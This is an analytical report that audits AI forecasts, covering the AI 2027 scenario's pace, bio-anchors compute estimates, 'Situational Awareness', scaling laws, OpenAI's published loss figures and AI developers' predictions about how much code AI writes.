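The pace has probably not been constant so far either. At a pace of 65%, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, the 16.5 months to mid-August 2026 covered 12.4 months. The two gradings used different predictions, but if they had used the same ones, the pace between them would have been about 87%. Anyone who thinks recent speed is the better guide would extrapolate the 87% rather than the cumulative 75%.

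Lifland and Kokotajlo recognise part of this problem. They expect growth in compute and research staff to slow, and in February they adjusted for it with a separate mathematical model. After the adjustment, the period from automated coding to superintelligence ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo also gives the multiplier little weight in his own forecast. In August he moved his date for automated coding only one month earlier because of it.

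### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In another update on 10 November 2026, the authors reached a very different conclusion about one part of the scenario. They relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

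The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) derives from this an acceleration due to AI of 1.7 times. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number, 2^0.8 = 1.74. The same calculation applied to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. The update puts an acceleration of 1.7 five months ahead of the scenario. About 19 months had passed since April 2025, so the pace on this measure would be 24 months of scenario progress in 19 months, or 1.26.

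The 1.7 refers to all progress, including the part that comes from additional compute, so it can't be compared directly with the uplift of 1.9 that the scenario reaches by the end of 2026. If half of progress came from compute and AI didn't speed up that half, software research would have to run 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

In August, uplift was well behind the other quantities. Three months later, a closely related measure was ahead of schedule. Some of this change could be real acceleration, but the earlier figure combined surveys, studies and judgement, while the later one comes from an assessment of a single company. Outsiders can't check that assessment properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

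Time horizons, by contrast, are behind the scenario. The authors wrote in February that a path at the scenario's speed would lead to an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November, METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model was 27 hours. The 80% horizon must be shorter, so it is more than two doublings behind. The gap is even larger under the authors' newer model, in which a path at the scenario's speed leads to a horizon of about a year. Revenue is much closer to the scenario, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so at least one of them had more than $50 billion.

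The update filters simulated futures rather than rescaling the scenario. Its main model simulates many possible futures, and the authors kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median of these, an AI system able to take over AI research arrives in February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May makes the date later, because it implies that the speedup is growing more slowly. Simpler extrapolations in the update give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

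Unlike assuming a constant pace, filtering simulations this way accounts for feedback between AI and research. But even the most aggressive version of the August model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. The filter therefore discards almost all of the model's simulated futures and keeps only the most extreme. The authors looked for the mistake in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

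All of them now think that AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that people who trusted the companies' earlier statements about their internal progress should have changed their minds months earlier.

### Can a most likely scenario be wrong?

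The November update reversed a change that had received much more publicity. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian report that draws on the *Guardian*, asked in its headline whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed, and announced that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The article itself reported that 2027 had been the most likely year, not the only possible one, and that the new expectation was fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

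Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to the scenario in November 2025 to prevent this misunderstanding. They explained that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true because AI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a few years before it. Somebody might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AI will probably take longer. If AI doesn't arrive in 2027, that is the outcome they gave an 80% chance.

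A scenario can also be too fast even if each step is the most likely one. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. If the writer always picks the likelier duration, the story takes 20 months. The chance that all ten steps take two months is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The most likely total is 36 months, with four slow steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, so they could have made this error. They may have avoided it, because they also used trend extrapolations and wargames, and 2027 matched the modal year of their forecasts.

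If the authors expected the world to be slower than their story, a pace of 1 is the wrong standard for testing their beliefs. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028, a year later than in the story. Counting from April 2025 to the middle of each year, the story takes 27 months and his median takes 39, so his expected pace was 0.69. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030, while the scenario's central path has one in March 2027, which implies a pace of about 0.37. The pace of 0.65 from February is close to what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than what Lifland expected. This comparison is rough because a forecaster can have a late median and still expect a fast start, for example if they fear an obstacle in 2028.

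None of this excuses errors in the dated predictions for 2025, which were presented as concrete and falsifiable. The prediction for SWE-bench Verified was wrong.

Their medians have also been unstable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons included METR's new set of tasks and faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By November, Lifland had moved his median for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but shifts of years within months show that the evidence constrains these medians only weakly.

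### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026 the authors decided that all their forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some of the authors were explicitly assuming that they did not. The authors edited the supplementary material to match the new definition.

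They argue that such forecasts are more informative than ones that mix technical difficulty with guesses about politics. The condition also suits people who are trying to change the outcome. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September, and the authors want companies and governments to slow frontier development. If that happens, an unconditional forecast of early superintelligence will fail because people heeded the warning.

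Because of this change, an auditor needs to record forecasts from before and after August in separate rows, since an earlier date in the August update could reflect new evidence about AI or just the removal of an allowance for regulation. The auditor also has to compare the edited material with a dated copy of the original.

The new forecasts can't be scored by dates alone because they assume that development isn't held back. Brendan Halstead, another of the authors, gave a 60% chance that coding would be automated by January 2030. If there were a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and only a 20% chance of automation by that date if one occurred, the unconditional probability would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. If both numbers were published, an auditor could score the 48% whatever happened, and the 60% if development was never held back.

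An auditor also has to decide whether the condition held. Development never goes quite as fast as technology allows, because companies have limited budgets and sometimes delay a model for safety tests. Read literally, the condition would excuse almost any forecast that comes true late. Lifland's November summary uses the looser phrase "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which doesn't count ordinary delays. The auditor would still need to know in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, to count as substantial.

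## Checking predictions about computing power and scaling

The dates in *AI 2027* depend partly on how much compute AI companies will have and how much it will improve their models. Forecasters who reason this way predict three things, often in a single sentence: how much compute a developer will use to train a model, how low this will bring the model's loss (its average error at predicting text), and what the model will then be able to do. Any of these predictions can be wrong even if the other two are right, so an auditor should check each one separately.

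### Separating wrong inputs from a wrong formula

A forecast of this kind puts a predicted input into a formula. Let f be the formula, X̂ the predicted input, X the actual input and C the outcome. The forecast is f(X̂), and its total error has two parts:

C − f(X̂) = [f(X) − f(X̂)] + [C − f(X)]

The term f(X) − f(X̂) is the error from wrong inputs, or how much the forecast would have changed if the forecaster had known the actual input. The term C − f(X) is the error of the formula, which would have remained even with the actual input. To separate the two, an auditor reruns the formula with the actual input, which is possible only if the forecaster wrote the formula down.

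An error in a forecast's inputs can cancel an error in its formula. For example, a forecaster in 2023 might know that GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 on some test data and expect OpenAI to reach 0.81 by the end of 2025. Her formula adds five points to the best score on a mathematics test for every 0.01 that the loss falls. The best score is 40%, so she predicts 90%. The loss then falls only to 0.90, but the score still reaches 90%. With the actual loss, her formula gives 45%. The error from wrong inputs is 45 − 90 = −45 points, and the error of the formula is 90 − 45 = +45 points. The total is zero, so an auditor who checked only the score would recommend her method.

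The test scores are invented, but something similar happened. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which published the loss figures, reports that this made the models far more capable without lowering their loss.

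### How climate scientists corrected old projections

A climate model can't work out how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so its users have to supply an assumption. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared projected warming with observed warming over the same years, which gives the total error. They then compared how strongly the models and the real climate responded to radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences:

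response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the increase in forcing from human causes, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. This comparison replaces rerunning each old model with the actual forcing. It assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, so that dividing by the forcing removes most of the error from wrong inputs.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were consistent after Hausfather and colleagues adjusted for forcing. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations included zero, so noisy data made the test easier to pass.

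The best-known case is the climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%. Part of the error came from its forcing, which grew 27% too fast. After adjusting for that, the model's response to forcing was only about 21% too strong (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21). Part of the 21% may arise because the modelled trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea, which makes the modelled trends about 7% higher.

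Skill scores, here measured against a "no change" baseline, show that the correction can also lower a model's grade:

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on response to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen, 1988, highest emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, most plausible | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
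| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The two 1970 models projected the temperature well because two mistakes offset each other. They left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made their response to forcing too strong. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the actual inputs. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, cautions that equal amounts of forcing from different causes can have different effects, and that the actual forcing remains uncertain, mainly because of aerosols. The method also doesn't work when a scenario is too far from reality. Hansen's lowest scenario came from the same model as the other two but failed the corrected test because its forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000.

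Climate modellers deserve this allowance because they made their results conditional on emissions. Someone who predicts a date for human-level AI without conditions is also responsible for the inputs, so the error still counts against them even though the split explains it.

### Rerunning an AI forecast with the actual inputs

In a widely read 2020 forecast, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI system, using five comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated when developers would have that much compute and arrived at a date around the 2050s. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

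Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error in Cotra's and Davidson's models to their forecasts of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Both expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's data to estimate that it had actually grown 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the forecast rate gives growth of about 600-fold, and Crox's rate gives about 140,000-fold.

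Most of the gap came from efficiency, which grew by about 200% a year, whereas Cotra had assumed about 30%. On a logarithmic scale, this explains roughly three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. She had started from a study of image-recognition systems in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. She had also written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

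When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030 instead of 2043, so the wrong inputs caused an error of 13 years. Nobody can calculate the formula's own error yet, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches what many people now expect, but those expectations are also forecasts, so they can't show whether the formula is right.

Whether a mistake counts as an input error or a formula error also depends on how the forecaster set up the model. Cotra listed efficiency among her inputs, so her mistake about it counts as an input error. If her formula had made ability depend on raw compute alone, the same mistake would have been a formula error. An auditor should follow the forecaster's own list of inputs, so that nobody can reclassify a mistake afterwards.

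### Old projections of compute

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported in May 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI wrote that, as long as the trend continued, people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the time, but it made no dated predictions.

In AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey argued in July 2018 that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. He calculated that if it lasted 3.5 years, until about January 2022, the largest run would take 10⁷ petaflop/s-days, or about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so three and a half years after January 2022, the largest known run was still 42% smaller than Carey's figure for January 2022.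 Larger undisclosed runs may exist.

Carey was right that the trend would end, though the ten-year limit was loose enough that the prediction was unlikely to be wrong. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years, compared with about 200,000-fold at the 2018 rate.

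AI still improved enormously during those years, which shows that predicting compute is not the same as predicting ability. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel had warned that OpenAI's data could support the opposite of the usual conclusion. If compute had grown that fast, progress up to 2018 had required more of it than people thought, and progress might slow once spending stopped growing so quickly. Compute growth did slow, but progress didn't, so his reading was no better a guide to the next eight years than the usual one.

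For the years to 2030, Epoch expects the current trends to continue. Starting from Grok 4, growth of fivefold a year leads to a run of about 3.5 × 10³⁰ operations at the end of 2030. Epoch also gives two reasons why growth could slow:

- Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and this could stop contributing after 2027. Removing a third of fivefold growth, on a logarithmic scale, leaves growth of about 2.9-fold a year.
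- The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The top companies have been able to grow faster because most AI compute still goes elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how fast the industry makes chips.

If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards, the largest training run at the end of 2030 would take about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 45 times fewer than on the fivefold trend. An auditor in 2031 will need to know which growth rate a forecaster assumed.

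### The audits of "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" depends on the same trends. He expected three things to each add half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year: training compute, the efficiency of training methods, and "unhobbling", which covers later improvements such as teaching a model to use tools. In June 2025, Nathan Delisle compared the essay's numbers with public data and concluded that the evidence roughly supported this pace.

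For compute, he started from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 and projected tenfold growth every two years. xAI's Grok 3 was at about 2.5 times the projected value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was at 0.57 times, by a speculative estimate, and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was at 0.18 times. The forecast looks too low if "frontier" means the largest run and too high if it means a typical leading model.

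Delisle suggested that Behemoth might get close to the line if he counted overheads such as communication between chips, but he didn't add these overheads to GPT-4's figure, so the two figures wouldn't be comparable.

His efficiency estimate uses the wrong time span. He combined published improvements into a total gain of 3.5 to 10 times and spread it over "the 15 months since GPT-4", which gives 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. But GPT-4 was 27 months old by then, so the same gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. The total is also uncertain because it includes savings that researchers had claimed for new training methods, and one reader commented that few such methods are ever used in large training runs.

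Unhobbling is harder still to measure. Delisle treated a rise from 15.6% to 71% on a mathematics test as a gain of about 4.5 times, a conversion he called unrigorous. By this measure, a model that starts at 50% can gain at most a factor of two, and nobody knows how much compute either improvement is equivalent to.

The essay's predictions about infrastructure are easier to check:

| Quantity in mid-2025 | Aschenbrenner's trend | Delisle's estimate |
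|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster, in Nvidia H100 chips | 300,000 | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Yearly investment in AI | $300 billion | $320 billion by four companies, not all of it for AI |
| AI chips made in the year | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| Share of the chipmaker TSMC's advanced production | Mid-teens | 6% to 7% |
| Share of US electricity | 3% | 2.3% to 2.9% |

Delisle wrote that the chip predictions had all come true, although by his own calculation AI's share of TSMC's advanced production was less than half of what the trend required. His electricity figure includes power plants that companies had contracted for but weren't yet using. Investment and the number of chips came close to the forecast, and he acknowledged that the largest cluster was behind.

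The two-year scorecard from 2026 covered eight of the essay's predictions. It rated three as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and left two for later. It relied on Delisle to rate the growth of effective compute as on track, so it added no evidence from the second year. That evidence would have been less favourable, because by July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch had used only about half of the roughly 9.7 × 10²⁶ operations on Aschenbrenner's trend line.

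Whether Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast for mid-2026 came true depends on whether AI companies are counted separately or together. No single company is known to have reached the $100 billion a year he forecast, but OpenAI and Anthropic together did.

Nearly everything in these two audits concerns inputs, such as chips and power plants. Aschenbrenner could have been right about all of these and still be wrong about AI matching human researchers by 2027. Delisle makes the same point in his conclusion.

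### From compute to loss

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling law for language models in 2020. They found that loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.050), where C now stands for training compute, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). They also worked out how developers should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave a very different answer, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it:

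| With 100 times as much compute | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 29 times larger | 10 times larger |
| Amount of training text | 3.5 times more | 10 times more |

Developers who followed the 2020 advice built models that were too large and trained them on too little text. They knew exactly how much compute they had, so the shortfall in their results came from an error in the formula. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives how much compute a developer effectively gains by switching from the 2020 rule to its replacement. The two rules diverge as compute grows, so the error hardly mattered in small experiments but wasted much more compute in large ones.

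Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the disagreement to two choices. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the parameters that convert text into numbers and back, which make up a large share of a small model, and had mostly studied small models. When Pearce and Song made the same choices with data simulated from the Chinchilla law, they got an exponent for model size close to Kaplan's 0.73 instead of Chinchilla's value of about 0.5. Kaplan's formula described the models his team had measured but failed when people extended it to much bigger ones.

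OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss went much better. The company fitted the formula L = aC^(−b) + c to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. In the formula, L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI controlled the compute, so the prediction had almost no input error and tested the formula alone. This is strong evidence that a developer can forecast the loss of its next model when it keeps its methods fixed. However, it is a single case, and OpenAI published the prediction at the same time as the outcome. OpenAI also did not publish the values of a, b and c, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules* estimates them from data points read off OpenAI's chart.

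Researchers still disagree about the right formula for dividing compute between model size and training text. The Chinchilla law adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of text. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of these terms to a power estimated from the data. For the largest current training runs, the two formulas give optimal ratios of text to model size that differ by a factor of 100.

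### From loss to test scores

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in a test score. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its success rate on whole problems goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A forecaster who looked only at the first two scores would think the model was making little progress.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found that they could predict a model's average error over many tasks from its loss, and left single tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, then looked at the 46 tasks one by one. They asked whether each followed a simple curve,

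y = a·exp(cx) + b

where y is performance on the task and x measures how badly the model predicts text. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, or showed too much noise or no trend. The two results are compatible because oddities in single tasks partly cancel in an average. A forecast of an index built from many tests is therefore safer than a forecast of any one test.

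Small changes in the set-up also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on different collections of text. Which of two collections looked better on CoQA, a question-answering test, depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. On another test, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in a second group's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. The models in that comparison were small, and the second group's had at most a billion parameters, so the 39% figure may not hold for today's systems.

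*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that loss does correspond to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even when researchers change the model's size or design. But companies keep changing their training data, so outside forecasters can seldom rely on that condition.

The formula linking compute to ability has also changed over time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup came around the time that reasoning models appeared. For training compute, Epoch AI gives a single growth rate of about fivefold a year since 2020. A forecaster who knew future compute exactly but kept using the earlier formula would have predicted only about half of the improvement after April 2024, and the entire error would have come from the formula.

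Some forecasts for individual benchmarks have still come fairly close. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for the beginning of 2026, and the best score at the end of 2025 was six points lower.

### OpenAI's record of its own models' loss

Until November 2026, outsiders had few loss figures for leading models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then published the company's results from GPT-3.5 onwards. They are in log-perplexity, another name for loss. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Raising e to minus the log-perplexity turns it back into a typical probability:

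| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |

The test set is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders normally can't run the test, but OpenAI gave Microsoft permission. Microsoft's result can be compared directly with OpenAI's because both companies' models divide text into pieces in the same way. The result shows how well Microsoft's model does on the test, but it doesn't confirm the numbers OpenAI reported for its own models.

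Outsiders can check whether ability follows loss by comparing these figures with each released model's results on public tests. From 2023 to late 2025, ability mostly didn't follow loss: abilities rose while the loss stayed nearly flat. In 2026 both improved quickly. Pachocki says the breakthroughs in mathematics began when OpenAI upgraded to the model at 0.76. Mowshowitz doubts that this shows cause and effect, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

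The flat stretch may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI's models divide text, made after GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new method splits the same code into 10% fewer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.91/0.9, or 1.01. A real improvement of 10% would then look like no change. Reporting the loss per character or byte of code would remove this problem.

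Outsiders can't use the release to check a scaling law, because it omits how much compute was used to train each model. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research. If the release included each model's training compute, outsiders could test part of that explanation by calculating how much of the fall an existing scaling law would have predicted. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it measured these losses on the same code it used for its prediction of GPT-4's loss, so outsiders can't combine the two sets of results.

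Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, but he also lists its weaknesses. It is hard to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to any useful task, and misses improvements made after the initial training, and its lowest possible value is unknown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

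He also forecasts further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Almost any impressive result at that level would seem to confirm this forecast. Before OpenAI trains such a model, he could name some tasks that no current model can do, give a probability for each, and say how much compute he expects the training to take.

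## What AI developers predicted and what followed

Pachocki's forecast of "transformative capabilities" is one of many that AI developers have made about their own systems. The table below lists eleven dated statements. Most were chosen because people still argue about them, so the table can't show how often developers' forecasts are right in general.

| Who and when | What they expected or aimed for | Kind | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
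|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years | Target | July 2027 | Open, and far from met |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (paraphrase) | Forecast | End of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | Forecast with "may" | End of 2025 | Partly right at best |
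| Mark Zuckerberg, early 2025 | "Probably in 2025", an AI that works like "a sort of mid-level engineer" | Forecast | End of 2025 | Probably some months late |
| Dario Amodei, 10 March 2025 | In "three to six months", AI "is writing 90 percent of the code" | Forecast | 10 September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Amodei, same interview | In twelve months, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | Forecast with "may" | 10 March 2026 | Had not happened by then |
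| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Forecast | Early 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 | Target | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish in 6 to 12 months | Forecast with "may" | January 2027 | Open |
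| Anthropic, 2026 | An operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter | Forecast | End of June 2026 | $974 million |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | If the trend holds, tasks that take people days "could come into range this year" | Conditional | End of 2026 | Happened |

### Three forecasts for 2025

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what its makers call the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 they had settled five of the eleven predictions. The only one they marked as correct was a bet by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who isn't an AI developer, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They marked the forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei as missed.

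Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than every human by the end of 2025 is the easiest to grade. AI was nowhere near that level by then. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at 87% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Ledger paraphrases Musk's prediction, and if he said "probably", the verdict should be softer.

Altman's forecast is harder to grade. The passage from his blog, quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI thinks it knows how to build artificial general intelligence*, includes the word "may", so neither outcome would prove it wrong. He also didn't say how many companies the agents would affect, or how much. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, treats the prediction as a failure. He is right about companies in general, but software was beginning to change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports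 that the amount of code each of the company's engineers added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. If Altman meant only the first few companies, the forecast was partly right.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger counts this forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether the software read scans better than radiologists did, which is what he predicted.

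Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made two forecasts within five months. The first was about what an AI can do. The second, in April 2025, was that AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on AI agents within 12 to 18 months. These are different claims, although Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused him of moving the goalposts. An auditor would need Meta's own records to grade the second forecast.

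Anthropic's data provide a rough test of the first forecast, because Zuckerberg said that other companies would have such an AI too. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. A 26% success rate seems too low for a mid-level engineer, but 76% might be enough, which would make the forecast about five months late. This conclusion is tentative, partly because Anthropic used another copy of Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

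### What Amodei said about code

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his forecast in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. It is unclear from the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), whose code he meant. The interviewer had asked how AI would affect employment, which suggests he meant code in general. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it, so critics were wrong to judge the forecast by whether 90% of programmers lost their jobs.

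The wording of the prediction changed as other people repeated it. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption presented the twelve-month possibility as a certainty. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was giving the period as six to nine months. Amodei himself mentioned only the six months in October 2025, as quoted in Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he has since made the much weaker claim that AI models produce "most of the code at major AI companies". That is probably true, but it is about the present, and "most" can mean as little as 51%.

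### How much code AI was writing

For code in general, the forecast was far off. Four months after the deadline, Fortune put AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, cites a *Science* study that attributed to AI about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries.

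The share of code written by AI has risen quickly since. Thubron collected figures from other companies in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*. Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and then 75%. Snap reported more than 65%, Airbnb 60% and the broadcaster Fubo about 35%. Thubron warns that these figures aren't always comparable, since some companies count new code, others code they have shipped, and others any work in which AI helped. Only Anthropic claimed 90%, and the companies that announce such numbers are probably among the heaviest users of AI.

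Whether the forecast came true at Anthropic depends on what counts as code. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research checked this against his other statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of merged lines (those engineers had accepted into the company's shared code). A minority of teams had reached about 90%. If the count included all useful code, such as single-use scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

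In January 2026, Anthropic's own accounts of how much of its code AI wrote differed. Boris Cherny, who leads its Claude Code product, said "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson said 70% to 90%. In June the company published a defined measure, reporting that it could attribute more than 80% of merged lines of code to Claude as of May 2026.

That figure may be too low, because Anthropic's attribution method has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools. Suppose the company attributes 82% of merged lines to Claude, 9% come from such tools, and people wrote the other 9%. Without the automatic lines, Claude's share is 82/91, or 90%. The same month's work can therefore miss or meet the forecast, depending on whether the auditor counts those lines.

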